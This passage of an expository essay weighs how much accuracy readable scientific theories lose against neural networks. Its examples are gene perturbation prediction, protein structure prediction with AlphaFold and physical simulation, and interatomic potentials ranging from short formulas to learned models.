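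Results from 2026 are less favourable to the simplest rules. *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* (Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods on six data sets. The best overall was a random forest, which is a black box, but its inputs came from the Gene Ontology, biologists' catalogue of what each gene's product does. *Harmonised benchmarking of foundation models for single-cell and spatial transcriptomics* (2026) found that, in one setting, numbers a language model had derived from descriptions of gene function were also particularly useful. Knowledge of mechanisms can evidently improve predictions even when the final model is unreadable.

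The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, set a harder problem in its 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge. Teams had to predict how three types of cell would respond to turning down each of 300 genes, given only measurements of those cells undisturbed. The leading teams mostly took measured responses from other cells and adjusted them, according to DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026). Two independent researchers came second using public data and no pretrained network, with separate modules for the direction and size of each change. The models still missed much of what makes each cell type different. Among the ten leading entries in the validation round, predicted responses to turning down the same gene had a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89 across cell types, while the measured responses had a similarity of 0.55.

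*Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma* (Wang, Mahmoudieh et al., December 1, 2026) describes a large language model from Google DeepMind that clearly beat the average response. The model was trained on more than 564 million single-cell profiles. Across 32 test settings, it recovered 49% of the achievable signal on one measure, compared with 33% for the average response and 31% for the best earlier model of similar breadth. The team also used it to choose compounds that might make thyroid cancer cells easier for engineered immune cells to attack. Some worked in the laboratory, though the effects varied between cell lines.

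Drug developers often have the opposite problem of finding the gene that causes a change they want. *How Far Can Linear Go?* (2026) cites a test in which three models built to predict the effects of changing genes were close to chance at identifying the gene responsible for an observed effect. CellGemma was not among them, but the test is still a reason to doubt that accurately predicting the effects of changing genes amounts to knowing the mechanism.

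### Short equations and other readable theories

Someone who demands legible theories need not demand short equations. Every short equation that people can reason with is a legible model, but so are the table of triplets and the engineer's circuit diagram. The best legible model is therefore at least as accurate as the best short equation:

$$E(\text{best legible model}) \le E(\text{best short equation}).$$

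So requiring a theory to be legible loses no more accuracy than requiring it to be an equation, and can lose less. The difference is large when predicting the order of amino acids in a protein. A program that uses the table of triplets is almost always right, but the table looks too irregular for anyone to expect a neat formula to replace it.

Some mechanisms are illegible even if we allow programs and diagrams. A full list of the chip's transistors and connections is enough to predict everything the chip does, but nobody could use it to foresee the next screen of a game. A complete wiring diagram of a cell would probably be even harder to use. Biologists also have no mechanism, legible or not, that covers the responses of thousands of genes at once, although AI systems have begun to write mechanistic models as programs.

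CellGemma's lead of 16 percentage points is thus a poor estimate of how much accuracy is lost by using legible models in this field, because it comes from comparing a very large network with an average, one of the crudest readable models. A readable program that combined known pathways with measurements from similar cells might close part of the gap, but CellGemma's developers did not test one.

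## Protein structure from physical simulation and from learned predictors

Scientists have a detailed physical theory of protein shapes to compare with the networks, which they lack for the responses of whole cells. Once a cell has joined up a protein's amino acids, the chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. Predicting this shape from the order of the amino acids was an open problem for more than fifty years. Working out one shape in the laboratory can take months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that about 100,000 proteins had known structures, out of billions of known sequences.

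### Anfinsen's hypothesis and Levinthal's puzzle

Experiments by the biochemist Christian Anfinsen are the main reason to think that a protein's sequence alone determines its shape. Around 1960 his group used chemicals to unfold ribonuclease, an enzyme that cuts RNA. When they removed the chemicals, the enzyme refolded and worked again, outside any cell. Anfinsen concluded that a protein in its normal surroundings settles into the shape with the lowest free energy. Free energy falls when atoms that attract each other come together, and rises when the chain and the water around it lose freedom to move. But some proteins need helper molecules to fold, some have no fixed shape, and some switch between two shapes.

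In 1969 the biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a protein could not find its best shape by searching at random. If each amino acid in a chain of 100 can take just three positions relative to the one before, the chain has $3^{100}$, or about $5 \times 10^{47}$, possible shapes. Trying ten trillion of them a second would take more than $10^{27}$ years, yet real proteins fold in microseconds to minutes. If each amino acid could find its position independently and then stay there, about 300 trials would be enough. Real chains are somewhere between random search and this independent search, because partly correct shapes tend to have lower energy, so the chain drifts towards the folded shape.

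A theorem from computer science seems to rule out predicting protein structure quickly. In a very simple model of folding, a protein is a string of beads on a grid, some of which repel water, and the best shape puts as many water-repelling beads as possible next to each other. Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved in 1998 that finding the best shape on a three-dimensional grid is NP-hard, so a fast method that worked for every string would also solve thousands of other problems with no known fast method.

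Like the theorems about magnets and spectral gaps, this one concerns the worst case, and evolved proteins are unlikely to be worst cases. The molecule itself has to reach its folded shape through random motion in water, and a chain that took years to do so would be useless to the organism. Evolution has therefore kept sequences that fold quickly, while most random sequences don't settle into one stable shape. The theorem leaves open whether a fast method exists for the proteins in living things.

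### Simulating a protein as it folds

The most direct way to predict a protein's shape is to simulate how its atoms move as it folds. This requires a force field, a formula (described in the next section) that gives the energy of any arrangement of atoms by adding up terms for stretched bonds, electrical attraction and so on. A computer surrounds the unfolded chain with thousands of water molecules and uses the force field to calculate the force on every atom. It then moves each atom according to Newton's laws for about two femtoseconds, or two millionths of a billionth of a second, and repeats the process. Longer steps would miss the fastest vibrations, so one millisecond of folding takes about 500 billion steps. A chemist can follow any one of these steps, but nobody can foresee the final shape, much as with Rule 30.

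The best demonstration that physical simulation works is *How Fast-Folding Proteins Fold* (2011), by Kresten Lindorff-Larsen, Stefano Piana and colleagues at D. E. Shaw Research in New York. They simulated twelve small proteins of 10 to 80 amino acids, all with the same force field, for between 100 microseconds and a millisecond each. The proteins repeatedly folded into the shapes experimenters had measured, then unfolded. The simulations ran on Anton, a supercomputer the company had designed only for this kind of calculation. Anton could simulate roughly ten microseconds a day, about a hundred times more than general-purpose machines of the time, so a millisecond took around three months.

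These simulations strongly support Anfinsen's hypothesis, because their only inputs were the sequence and the physics. But the team chose proteins that fold unusually fast. At Anton's speed, a protein that takes one second to fold would have taken about 270 years to simulate. Later machines are much faster, but a typical human protein is several times longer than any of the twelve proteins simulated.

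Physical simulation needed accurate force fields as well as computing time. A folded protein is usually only slightly more stable than the unfolded chain, so small errors in many terms of the force field can add up and produce the wrong predicted shape. Jumper and colleagues list the difficulty of making physical models accurate enough among the reasons this approach stalled. By around 2010, according to the commentary *Starting at Go*, researchers were turning to statistical methods because physics alone seemed unlikely to reach atomic accuracy.

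### Learning from related sequences

The statistical methods use patterns that evolution has left in the sequences of related proteins. Suppose a positively charged amino acid touches a negatively charged one in the folded protein. If a mutation makes the first one negative, the two repel each other and the protein becomes less stable, unless the second changes as well. Over millions of years the two positions therefore tend to change together, even if they are far apart along the chain. Researchers line up the sequences of thousands of related proteins from different species and look for positions that change together. About 98% of the pairs that have evolved together are close in space, according to *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (Lee and Porter, 2026). With enough of these pairs, researchers can work out the overall fold.

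DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 was the first program to regularly turn such clues into accurate structures. It is a neural network with about 93 million parameters that takes as input the protein's sequence aligned with those of related proteins. The network keeps one table for the aligned sequences and another for inferences about each pair of amino acids, and 48 successive blocks update each table using the other.

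The pair table has to describe a physically possible shape. If amino acid A is 5 ångströms (Å, ten-billionths of a metre) from B, and B is 5 Å from C, then A and C cannot be more than 10 Å apart. The designers therefore made the network update each pair using the triangles it forms with other amino acids. A final module places every amino acid in space, and the calculation then runs again with its own output as an extra input. DeepMind trained the network first on measured structures, and then on a mixture of these and the network's own most confident predictions.

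AlphaFold 2 contains a good deal of geometry but little physics. It uses a force field at the end to remove distorted bonds and overlapping atoms, but Jumper and colleagues found that this step did not make the structures more accurate.

The standard test is CASP, a contest held every two years in which teams predict protein structures that experimenters have not yet made public. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 predicted the backbones of 87 protein domains (parts that fold as units) with a median error of 0.96 Å, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best entry had a median error of 2.8 Å. Jumper and colleagues then tested the network on 3,144 protein chains that were newer than its training data and had no close relatives in it, and found a median error of 1.46 Å.

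The runner-up, from David Baker's group at the University of Washington, also relied on neural networks, so the gap between 0.96 and 2.8 Å does not measure how much accuracy is lost by using a legible method. A readable alternative is to copy the shape of a related protein whose structure is known. AlphaFold 2 was considerably more accurate than this method even where a close relative was available, and many proteins have no such relative.

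### Structure prediction in late 2026

The *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment*, which covers the 2024 contest, calls predicting the fold of a single protein domain "nearly solved" and reports that entrants missed no target's fold. The structures of groups of proteins bound together are still difficult to predict. In the same contest, more than 30% of these targets were highly challenging, especially antibodies attached to the molecules they recognise. Each team got only about a quarter of the challenging ones right, according to the *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*.

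The results of the 2026 protein structure prediction contest came out at the end of November. Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, report that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and protein complexes. Its system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction engines in parallel and picks the best of the structures they produce.

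Most recent systems predict a protein together with whatever is attached to it. AlphaFold 3 (2024) added DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules such as drugs. It is a diffusion model, which starts from randomly placed atoms and gradually moves them into a plausible arrangement. Open models of the same kind include Chai-1, Protenix and Boltz-2. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) concludes that AlphaFold 3 is still better than Boltz-2 at predicting structures, though Boltz-2 also estimates how tightly a drug binds. Biohub (2026), a research organisation in California, released the open model ESMFold2 in May, together with a language model it had trained on about 2.8 billion protein sequences.

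Companies with private models have reported further gains. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of Google DeepMind, announced IsoDDE and reported that it more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a hard test with unfamiliar combinations of proteins and drug-like molecules. In November the start-up Geodesic Intelligence released NovaAtom-Lite, which scored higher than IsoDDE on the FoldBench benchmark, according to Xinzhiyuan's *10年太慢！顾全全团队叫板Dario* (2026).

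General-purpose AI agents can also predict structures to some extent. Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Dream-Folding-Bench* that coding agents did reasonably well when they could search sequence and structure databases, but much worse when they could not.

### Signs of a learned energy function

A network could predict structures accurately because it has learned how atoms interact, or because it has learned which sequences go with which shapes. In the second case, it would be much less reliable for proteins unlike those in its training data. According to *AI for Biologists* (2026), language models trained on proteins capture patterns but do not represent the forces that drive folding.

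Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, argue that AlphaFold 2 learned something closer to physics, an internal energy function that can rate any proposed shape, and that it needs related sequences only to find roughly the right starting shape. They tested this on 133 proteins, each with thousands of decoys, which are candidate shapes of varying quality. They gave AlphaFold 2 a protein's sequence and one decoy at a time, with no related sequences, and scored each decoy by the network's confidence and by how closely the network's output matched the decoy.

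The rank correlation between these scores and the true quality of the decoys averaged 0.925. It was 0.831 for a network that other researchers had built for this purpose, and 0.760 for the hand-designed energy function of Rosetta, a widely used program. AlphaFold 2's training data probably included the true structures of many of these proteins, so a second test on targets from the 2020 contest is more convincing. AlphaFold 2 again picked out good structures better than any method entered for that task.

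The decoy test is also one of the few direct measurements in this field of how much accuracy a legible formula loses, because both methods ranked the same decoys and a chemist can read the separate terms of Rosetta's formula. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match to the true structure, Rosetta's top choices averaged 0.901 and AlphaFold 2's averaged 0.933, so the legible formula was only slightly worse at recognising a good shape. Finding a good shape is harder, and even AlphaFold 2 averaged only 0.408 without decoys or related sequences.

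However, Roney and Ovchinnikov use the word "energy" loosely, to mean a function that has its best value near the true structure and generally tracks how likely a shape is. Such a function need not give physically correct energies, so a network could have one and still be badly wrong about the effects of changing the protein.

### Tests with drugs and damaged binding sites

Small molecules are a harder test because there is no evolutionary record of how a new drug fits into a protein. AlphaFold 3 initially seemed to do very well. *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* reports that, when told which pocket to use, the model placed 93.2% of molecules in the standard PoseBusters benchmark within 2 Å of their true position. AutoDock Vina, a conventional program that scores positions with a short physics-based formula, reaches about 60%.

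Those figures suggest an accuracy loss of about 33 percentage points, but much of the benchmark resembled AlphaFold 3's training data. Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, found that 87% of the benchmark's complexes were more than 50% similar to a training example, by a measure that compares the pocket and the molecule's position in it. They built a new test from 2,600 complexes that appeared after the training cutoffs of four leading models, including AlphaFold 3. All four did well on complexes similar to training examples and much worse on unfamiliar ones. Boltz-2 had trained on more than 25,000 additional database entries, but this did not noticeably help with unfamiliar complexes.

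Škrinjar and colleagues also tried copying the position of the molecule from the most similar training example. For familiar complexes, this was nearly as accurate as AlphaFold 3 when they judged only the molecule's position. The comparison overstates the accuracy of copying because they used the right answer to choose which example to copy. Still, it suggests that a readable rule could achieve much of AlphaFold 3's accuracy for complexes that closely resemble a training example.

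A conventional docking program did about equally well on familiar and unfamiliar complexes when it started from the protein's true shape, so the unfamiliar ones were no harder physically. But drug developers usually don't know that shape in advance. When the program started from AlphaFold 3's predicted shapes instead, it too did worse on unfamiliar complexes.

In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested four predictors on binding sites they had altered to disrupt binding. In one case, they used the enzyme CDK2, which has 11 amino acids that touch ATP, a molecule that supplies energy in cells. They replaced all 11 with glycine, the smallest amino acid, and in another test with phenylalanine, which is bulky and should fill the pocket. With glycine, all four predictors still placed ATP in its original position. With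 phenylalanine, two still placed it entirely inside the pocket, and some of the predicted structures had overlapping atoms.

The researchers checked these predictions with physical simulations, in which ATP stayed bound 61% of the time in the natural enzyme, 42% with glycine and 0% with phenylalanine. The glycine predictions were therefore more reasonable than they look, while the phenylalanine predictions were physically impossible.

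Masters and colleagues repeated the changes on 285 complexes with AlphaFold 3. For the natural proteins, 78% of its more confident predictions put the molecule in the right place. After the changes ruined the site, between 42% and 52% still put it there, depending on the type of change. They attribute this to the search for related sequences, which returns almost the same relatives after a few changes, so the network's input barely changes.

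No natural protein has a binding site like these, so the tests reveal little about how well the networks predict natural proteins. The tests matter more for redesigning a protein or predicting the effect of a mutation. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) found that AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2 also had limited accuracy in predicting how ordinary single mutations deform a protein, particularly the mutations with large effects.

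IsoDDE's results suggest that a network can do much better than AlphaFold 3 on unfamiliar complexes. But a higher score does not show whether the improvement came from learning physics or from more relevant data.

### Proteins with two folds

A network that had learned the physics should also predict both shapes of a protein that has two. Part of the protein RfaH, for example, changes from helices to flat sheets when the protein binds to its partners in the cell. In *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* (2024), Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues tested AlphaFold 2 and 3 on 92 such proteins and generated more than 280,000 structures. The networks produced both folds for only 32 of the proteins, although both were probably in the training data in most cases. They produced the alternative fold for only one of seven proteins outside the training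 data. AlphaFold 2 was also no better than chance at favouring the fold with the lower energy.

Hannah Wayment-Steele and colleagues have argued that AlphaFold 2 can infer a protein's second fold from sequence positions that change together. They divided the relatives of RfaH and another protein, Mad2, into 345 clusters of similar sequences. AlphaFold 2 predicted a measured fold at least half the time with 12 of the clusters. Scrambling the sequences so that positions no longer changed together lowered its success rate.

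Lee and Porter reply that AlphaFold 2's training data already included these folds (Porter also worked on the test with 92 proteins). They gave the same 12 clusters to CFold, a version of AlphaFold 2 that Patrick Bryant and Frank Noé had retrained without the alternative structures. None of its 1,200 predictions matched experiment. This is good evidence that AlphaFold 2 relied on memorized structures for these two proteins. But CFold correctly predicted 57% of the alternative shapes in Bryant and Noé's test, none of which were in its training data, so it had learned something that carries over to new cases. Most of these shapes involved small or moderate changes, such as two parts of a protein moving relative to each other.

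Hasyim (2026), in *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?*, measured how often Boltz-2 produces each possible shape of a protein, including very rare ones. Chignolin, an artificial protein with ten amino acids, is unfolded about 45% of the time in experiments, but Boltz-2 predicts it outside its folded state only 0.0025% of the time. This corresponds to an energy error of about 6 kilocalories per mole, comparable to the stability of many small proteins. By contrast, a version of chignolin folded and unfolded repeatedly in Lindorff-Larsen and colleagues' simulations.

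Boltz-2 had still learned some physics. The enzyme Src has an active and an inactive form, and Boltz-2 produced only the inactive one. But the parts that moved most in its predictions were mostly the parts that differ between the two forms (rank correlation 0.84). The network seems to identify which parts of the protein are flexible but greatly underestimates how much they move.

### Which meaning of "no compact law" applies

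Protein folding fits Dirac's description of chemistry. Scientists know the relevant physics, but working out its consequences for a full-sized protein takes far too much computation. Anfinsen's short law says that a protein takes the shape with the lowest free energy, but this law, like Rule 30, is hard to use.

Decades of work by many groups have failed to produce a short formula that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, though no one has proved that such a formula is impossible. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that AlphaFold 2 does not derive its structures from a compact theory either. No legible method comes close to the accuracy of neural networks on full-sized proteins, so choosing a legible method here means giving up much accuracy.

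AlphaFold 2 can often predict a protein's final shape in minutes or hours, when a simulation would need years to reach it, so computational irreducibility does not apply to the final shape. But a simulation starts from the protein's sequence alone, while AlphaFold 2 also uses the sequences of evolutionarily related proteins and is much less accurate without them.

Structure predictors give a protein's final shape but leave largely unanswered how the protein reaches it. Chemistry World's *Exploring AlphaFold's knowledge of energy landscapes* reports that some scientists said AlphaFold had sidestepped the folding problem by learning associations between sequences and shapes. Physical simulations show how a protein folds. Lindorff-Larsen and colleagues simulated twelve proteins and found that most followed a single main path, on which the chain took on roughly the right overall layout early.

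Some researchers have suggested that the wrong shapes AlphaFold 2 sometimes predicts are intermediate stages of folding. Chakravarty and colleagues compared one of these shapes, for the protein RfaH, with an intermediate observed in experiments. AlphaFold 2 had confidently predicted a beta hairpin where the real intermediate tends to form a helix.

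## Forces between atoms from formulas, quantum calculations and neural networks

An interatomic potential is a rule that gives the energy of any arrangement of atoms. The force on each atom follows from how steeply that energy changes as the atom moves. The force fields that chemists use to simulate folding proteins are one kind of interatomic potential, and similar step-by-step simulations let scientists study how a metal melts or how ions travel through a battery. Forces between atoms make a good test of legible theories because people have written short formulas for the same energies that neural networks now predict, and researchers can check both against quantum mechanics.

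### Short formulas for argon and copper

The Lennard-Jones formula, the best-known potential, gives the energy of two atoms a distance $r$ apart:

$$V(r) = 4\varepsilon\left[\left(\frac{\sigma}{r}\right)^{12} - \left(\frac{\sigma}{r}\right)^{6}\right].$$

The first term makes atoms repel each other at very short distances, and the second makes them attract each other when they are further apart. The constant $\sigma$ sets the size of the atoms and $\varepsilon$ the strength of the attraction. The argon potential in *Fast, accurate, and transferable many-body interatomic potentials by symbolic regression* (Hernandez, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2019) corresponds to a $\sigma$ of 3.35 Å and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.0123 electronvolts (eV), so the energy is lowest when two atoms are 3.76 Å apart. A reader can see without any simulation that halving the distance multiplies the repulsion by 4,096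 but the attraction by only 64, so argon atoms strongly resist overlapping. The energy of a whole crystal or liquid is the sum of the energies of all its pairs of atoms.

Adding up the energies of pairs of atoms works badly for metals. Moving a copper atom from inside a crystal to its surface, which leaves an empty site called a vacancy, takes about 1.3 eV. Pulling an atom away from the crystal completely takes about 3.5 eV. Any sum over pairs makes these two energies nearly equal, because both processes break the same net number of bonds.

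Embedded-atom potentials, which physicists developed in the 1980s, fix this by making each bond weaker as an atom gains neighbours. In the Sutton-Chen version for copper, the energy of atom $i$ is

$$E_i = \sum_j \frac{644.52}{r_{ij}^{9}} - \sqrt{\sum_j \frac{527.62}{r_{ij}^{6}}},$$

where $j$ runs over its neighbours, with distances in Å and energies in eV. If all the neighbours are equally far away, the first one adds one unit of attraction, while the twelfth adds only about 0.15.

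### Density functional theory

Quantum mechanics determines the energy of any group of atoms, but as Dirac complained about chemistry, the equation is usually too complicated to solve exactly. Its unknown is a function of three coordinates for every electron. Density functional theory (DFT), which Walter Kohn and others developed in the 1960s, works instead with the density of the electrons, a function of only three coordinates however many electrons there are. A computer guesses the density, solves the equations for electrons moving in it to get a new density, and repeats until the density stops changing. DFT is exact in principle, but nobody knows the exact form of one term, so physicists approximate it (a later section covers attempts to learn this term with a neural network).

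The computing time for DFT typically grows at least as fast as the cube of the number of electrons, according to *A Performance and Cost Assessment of Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (Zuo, Chen and colleagues, 2019). A sample twice as large therefore takes at least eight times as long to simulate. In practice, this limits simulations to about 1,000 atoms and a few hundred picoseconds (trillionths of a second). With an embedded-atom formula, the time grows only in proportion to the number of atoms. A simulation of a million atoms takes a thousand times longer than one of a thousand atoms with the formula, and at least a billion times longer with DFT.

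### How a learned potential works

To build a learned potential, researchers run DFT on many small arrangements of atoms and fit a flexible function to the results. They can't just tabulate the energy, because a table with ten values for each coordinate would need $10^{30}$ entries for ten atoms. Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz (2026), in *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, explain how most designs avoid this problem. They split the total energy into a sum over atoms,

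$$E = \sum_i E_i,$$

where each $E_i$ depends directly only on atoms within a cutoff distance, usually 4 to 6 Å. A potential trained on a few dozen atoms can then simulate a million.

The energy must stay the same if someone rotates the sample, shifts it or swaps two identical atoms. Jörg Behler and Michele Parrinello ensured this by describing the surroundings of each atom with sums such as

$$G_i = \sum_{j} e^{-\eta (R_{ij} - R_s)^2} f_c(R_{ij}),$$

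where $R_{ij}$ is the distance from atom $i$ to neighbour $j$. This sum roughly counts the neighbours at a distance close to $R_s$, and $\eta$ sets how strict the count is. The factor $f_c$ falls smoothly to zero at the cutoff, so an atom that crosses it causes no sudden jump in energy. Rotating the sample leaves all the distances unchanged, and the order of the neighbours doesn't affect a sum. Similar sums include the angles between pairs of neighbours. A neural network then turns these numbers into $E_i$.

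The force on each atom is the derivative of the total energy with respect to its position $\mathbf{r}_i$, with the sign reversed:

$$\mathbf{F}_i = -\frac{\partial E}{\partial \mathbf{r}_i}.$$

Forces also supply most of the training data. For example, 150 snapshots of 32 copper atoms gave Hernandez's team 150 energies and 14,400 force components.

Some networks predict the forces directly, which is two to three times faster than deriving them from a predicted energy. But those forces may not match any energy function, so a simulated atom that moves around a loop can return to its starting point with more energy than it had at first.

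### From single elements to the whole periodic table

The method Behler and Parrinello published in 2007 splits the energy into a sum over atoms, an idea that came from the embedded-atom formulas and their relatives. Earlier networks had predicted the energy of the whole system at once, which restricted them to small molecules or molecules on rigid surfaces.

Zuo and colleagues compared several kinds of learned potential on six elements, including copper and silicon, using the same DFT data for each kind. All of them had far smaller errors in energy and force than the best available formulas. However, this comparison overstates how much accuracy is lost by using a legible formula, because other researchers had fitted the formulas earlier to different data. Adding parameters to a learned potential generally made it more accurate but slower, and beyond a certain point accuracy improved little.

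With only a few hundred training structures per element, the neural network had some of the largest energy errors among the learned potentials. SNAP, which adds up fixed measures of an atom's surroundings, each multiplied by a fitted weight, also had relatively large errors, but it was among the best at predicting the energies of crystal forms missing from the training data.

Lysogorskiy and colleagues argue that embedded-atom formulas and modern networks belong to one family. In principle, one can write an atom's energy as a long sum with terms for pairs of atoms, triples, and so on. An embedded-atom formula keeps the pair terms and applies a simple function to them, such as the square root. Networks include many more terms and learn the function. On a copper and silicon benchmark, a long sum with a square root was faster and more accurate than potentials that used neural networks. Even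 without a neural network, its many fitted coefficients made it unreadable.

Early learned potentials each covered one or a few materials. M3GNet (2022) and MACE-MP-0 (2023) cover most of the periodic table. These networks pass information between neighbouring atoms, so an atom's energy can depend on atoms beyond the cutoff. Meta trained UMA (2025) on about 500 million arrangements of atoms, including molecules, crystals and catalysts.

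Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues (2025) introduced Matbench Discovery, the main public ranking of these potentials. It measures how well the potentials pick out stable crystals, so that researchers can run DFT only on promising candidates. The F1 score in the table combines the share of predicted stable crystals that are stable with the share of stable crystals found, and 1 is perfect. The last column gives the error in predicting how well a crystal conducts heat, from 0 (perfect) to 2. The figures are from late November 2026.

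| Potential | Parameters | Training structures | F1 | Energy error (meV per atom) | Heat conduction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHGNet | 413,000 | 1.58 million | 0.613 | 63 | 1.717 |
| Nequix MP | 708,000 | 1.58 million | 0.751 | 44 | 0.446 |
| MACE-MP-0 | 4.69 million | 1.58 million | 0.669 | 57 | 0.682 |
| DPA-4.0.1-Pro-MPtrj | 22.8 million | 1.58 million | 0.857 | 29 | 0.211 |
| DPA-4.1C-Air-OAM | 434,000 | 113 million | 0.799 | 34 | 0.615 |
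| DPA-4.1-Air-OAM | 5.15 million | 113 million | 0.921 | 19 | 0.136 |
| DPA-4.1-Max-OAM | 99 million | 113 million | 0.933 | 17 | 0.090 |
| PET-OAM-XL | 730 million | 113 million | 0.924 | 19 | 0.119 |

Among the three DPA-4.1 models, increasing the parameters from 434,000 to 5.15 million nearly halves the energy error, but a further nineteenfold increase only lowers it from 19 to 17 thousandths of an eV (meV). The Pareto front is therefore almost flat above about five million parameters, already far more than anyone can read. Accuracy also depends on a model's design. Nequix MP has less than a sixth of MACE-MP-0's parameters and was trained on the same data, but it is more accurate on all three measures.

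Small models lose the most accuracy on heat conduction, which depends on how the energy surface curves. *ILMlip* (2026) reports the same pattern in another family of potentials. Models that predict forces directly lose even more accuracy on heat conduction. One such model, eqV2 M, has an F1 of 0.917 but a heat conduction error of 1.771.

None of the 49 potentials listed is a short formula. Researchers have to fit an embedded-atom formula separately to each metal or alloy, while the benchmark's crystals combine elements from across the periodic table. The ranking includes no readable model, so it can't show how much less accurate one would be.

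Formulas are still much faster. Learned potentials are typically 100 to 1,000 times slower than classical ones, according to *Generalizability of Functional Forms for Interatomic Potential Models Discovered by Symbolic Regression* (2022). One of Hernandez and colleagues' formulas takes 2.1 microseconds per atom per step. At that speed, simulating a million atoms for a million steps, which covers about a nanosecond of simulated time, would take 24 days. A potential 100 times slower would take almost seven years on the same hardware. A less accurate formula can therefore give a better answer when a question requires a very large or long simulation.

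### Short formulas found by computer search

Hernandez and colleagues provide the best evidence that accurate potentials can be short. They used symbolic regression to search for copper potentials made from basic arithmetic, powers, distances and sums over neighbours. When they gave the program data from the Lennard-Jones and Sutton-Chen formulas, it recovered the form of both. They then trained it on DFT results for 75 arrangements of 32 atoms. One of the formulas it found, GP1, is

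$$E_i = \sum_j \left(r^{10.21-5.47r} - 0.21^{r}\right) f(r) + \frac{0.97}{\sum_j 0.33^{r} f(r)},$$

where $r$ is the distance to neighbour $j$ and $f(r)$ fades out the interaction between 3 and 5 Å. The last term falls as neighbours get closer, which holds the metal together. A reader can also spot a flaw. If an atom loses all its neighbours, the bottom of the fraction goes to zero and the energy becomes infinite, so nobody should use GP1 to simulate copper evaporating. Finding such a limit in a neural network would take experiments.

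The formula GP1 has 21 symbols, and its errors on copper's three elastic constants (which measure stiffness) are at most 7%. GP2 has 28 symbols and errors of at most 1.2%. The Sutton-Chen formula has 15 symbols and errors of up to 29%, while an embedded-atom potential with 158 symbols has errors of at most 0.5%. The researchers used the elastic constants to choose GP1 and GP2 from a list of candidates, so these figures somewhat overstate the two formulas' accuracy. Surface energy is a fairer test because the training data contained no surfaces. GP1 underestimated copper's average surface energy by 8%, while most earlier formulas of this type are off by 30% or more.

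The formulas GP1 and GP2 were about as accurate as a neural network for copper by Nongnuch Artrith and Behler on many properties of the solid metal, but much less accurate on surfaces. However, the network was trained on 554,187 atomic environments, including many surfaces, and the formulas on only 2,400. According to *Generalizability of Functional Forms*, the forms of these formulas also work well for silver, nickel and palladium after refitting.

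In *Physically Interpretable Interatomic Potentials via Symbolic Regression and Reinforcement Learning*, Varughese, Loeffler and colleagues (2025) found longer formulas for copper. For arrangements close to a perfect crystal, one had an energy error of 4.8 meV per atom, compared with 38.8 for Sutton-Chen. But the new formula had been trained on these arrangements, while Sutton-Chen had been fitted to other properties. The researchers did not report errors for a neural network on the same data, so the result doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by using the formula instead. The formula also badly overestimated the energy of one boundary between two copper crystals, giving 3.0 joules per square metre instead of 0.85.

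Lazarev and Ustyuzhanin (2025), in *Symbolic regression for defect interactions in 2D materials*, compared formulas and networks directly. They studied sheets a few atoms thick with missing or substituted atoms, and found a formula for how each pair of defects interacts. For a missing molybdenum atom and a missing sulphur atom a distance $x$ apart in molybdenum disulphide, the energy per defect in eV is

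$$4.895 + \left(\cos(0.5)\cos(8-2x) - 1\right)x^2 e^{-x}.$$

The energy rises and falls with distance and settles at 4.895 eV when the defects are far apart. Electrons in a metal produce a similar pattern when they rearrange around an impurity, so the formula suggests a cause that physicists can investigate.

In molybdenum disulphide with at most three defects, the formulas and the best network both had an average error of 4 meV per defect, so the formulas lost no accuracy. In tungsten diselenide, the errors were 30 meV for the formulas and 6 meV for the network. With 4 to 25 defects, the formulas' errors were two to three times the network's in all five materials tested. This is partly because the formulas came from samples with only two defects, while the network had also trained on samples with many defects. The formulas also add up interactions between pairs of defects, which leaves out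 interactions among three or more.

The choice of input made an even bigger difference. For crowded molybdenum disulphide, the same type of network had an error of 136 meV when given every atom and 23 meV when given only the defects, while the formulas had an error of 50 meV. A person's idea to leave out the other atoms therefore reduced the error more than replacing the formulas with the resulting network did.

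Roy, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Symbolic Regression for Equation Discovery via Operator-Induced and Regularized Symbolic Forests*, looked for formulas that predict catalytic activity, rather than forces, in oxide perovskites, a class of crystals that includes promising catalysts. They compared formula-search programs only with each other, so their results don't show how much accuracy is lost by using a formula. Their own program returns several plausible formulas because it's often impossible to tell from a small data set which is right, an example of Breiman's Rashomon effect.

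### Errors away from the training data

General-purpose potentials can make systematic errors when atoms are far from their resting positions. Deng, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning*, tested M3GNet, CHGNet and MACE-MP-0 on surfaces, defects, vibrations and moving ions. All three usually predicted energies and forces that were too small, as if the materials were softer than they are. In a test of 1,000 crystals whose atoms were shaken by heat, this happened in more than 90% of cases. They trace the problem to the training data, which came mostly from atoms settling into stable positions, where forces are small.

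This softening can make some predictions badly wrong. A magnesium ion moving through a crystal has to cross an energy barrier, and MACE-MP-0's average error in the barrier's height was 0.30 eV. The rate of crossing depends exponentially on the height, so at room temperature, predicting a barrier 0.30 eV too low makes the predicted rate about 100,000 times too high.

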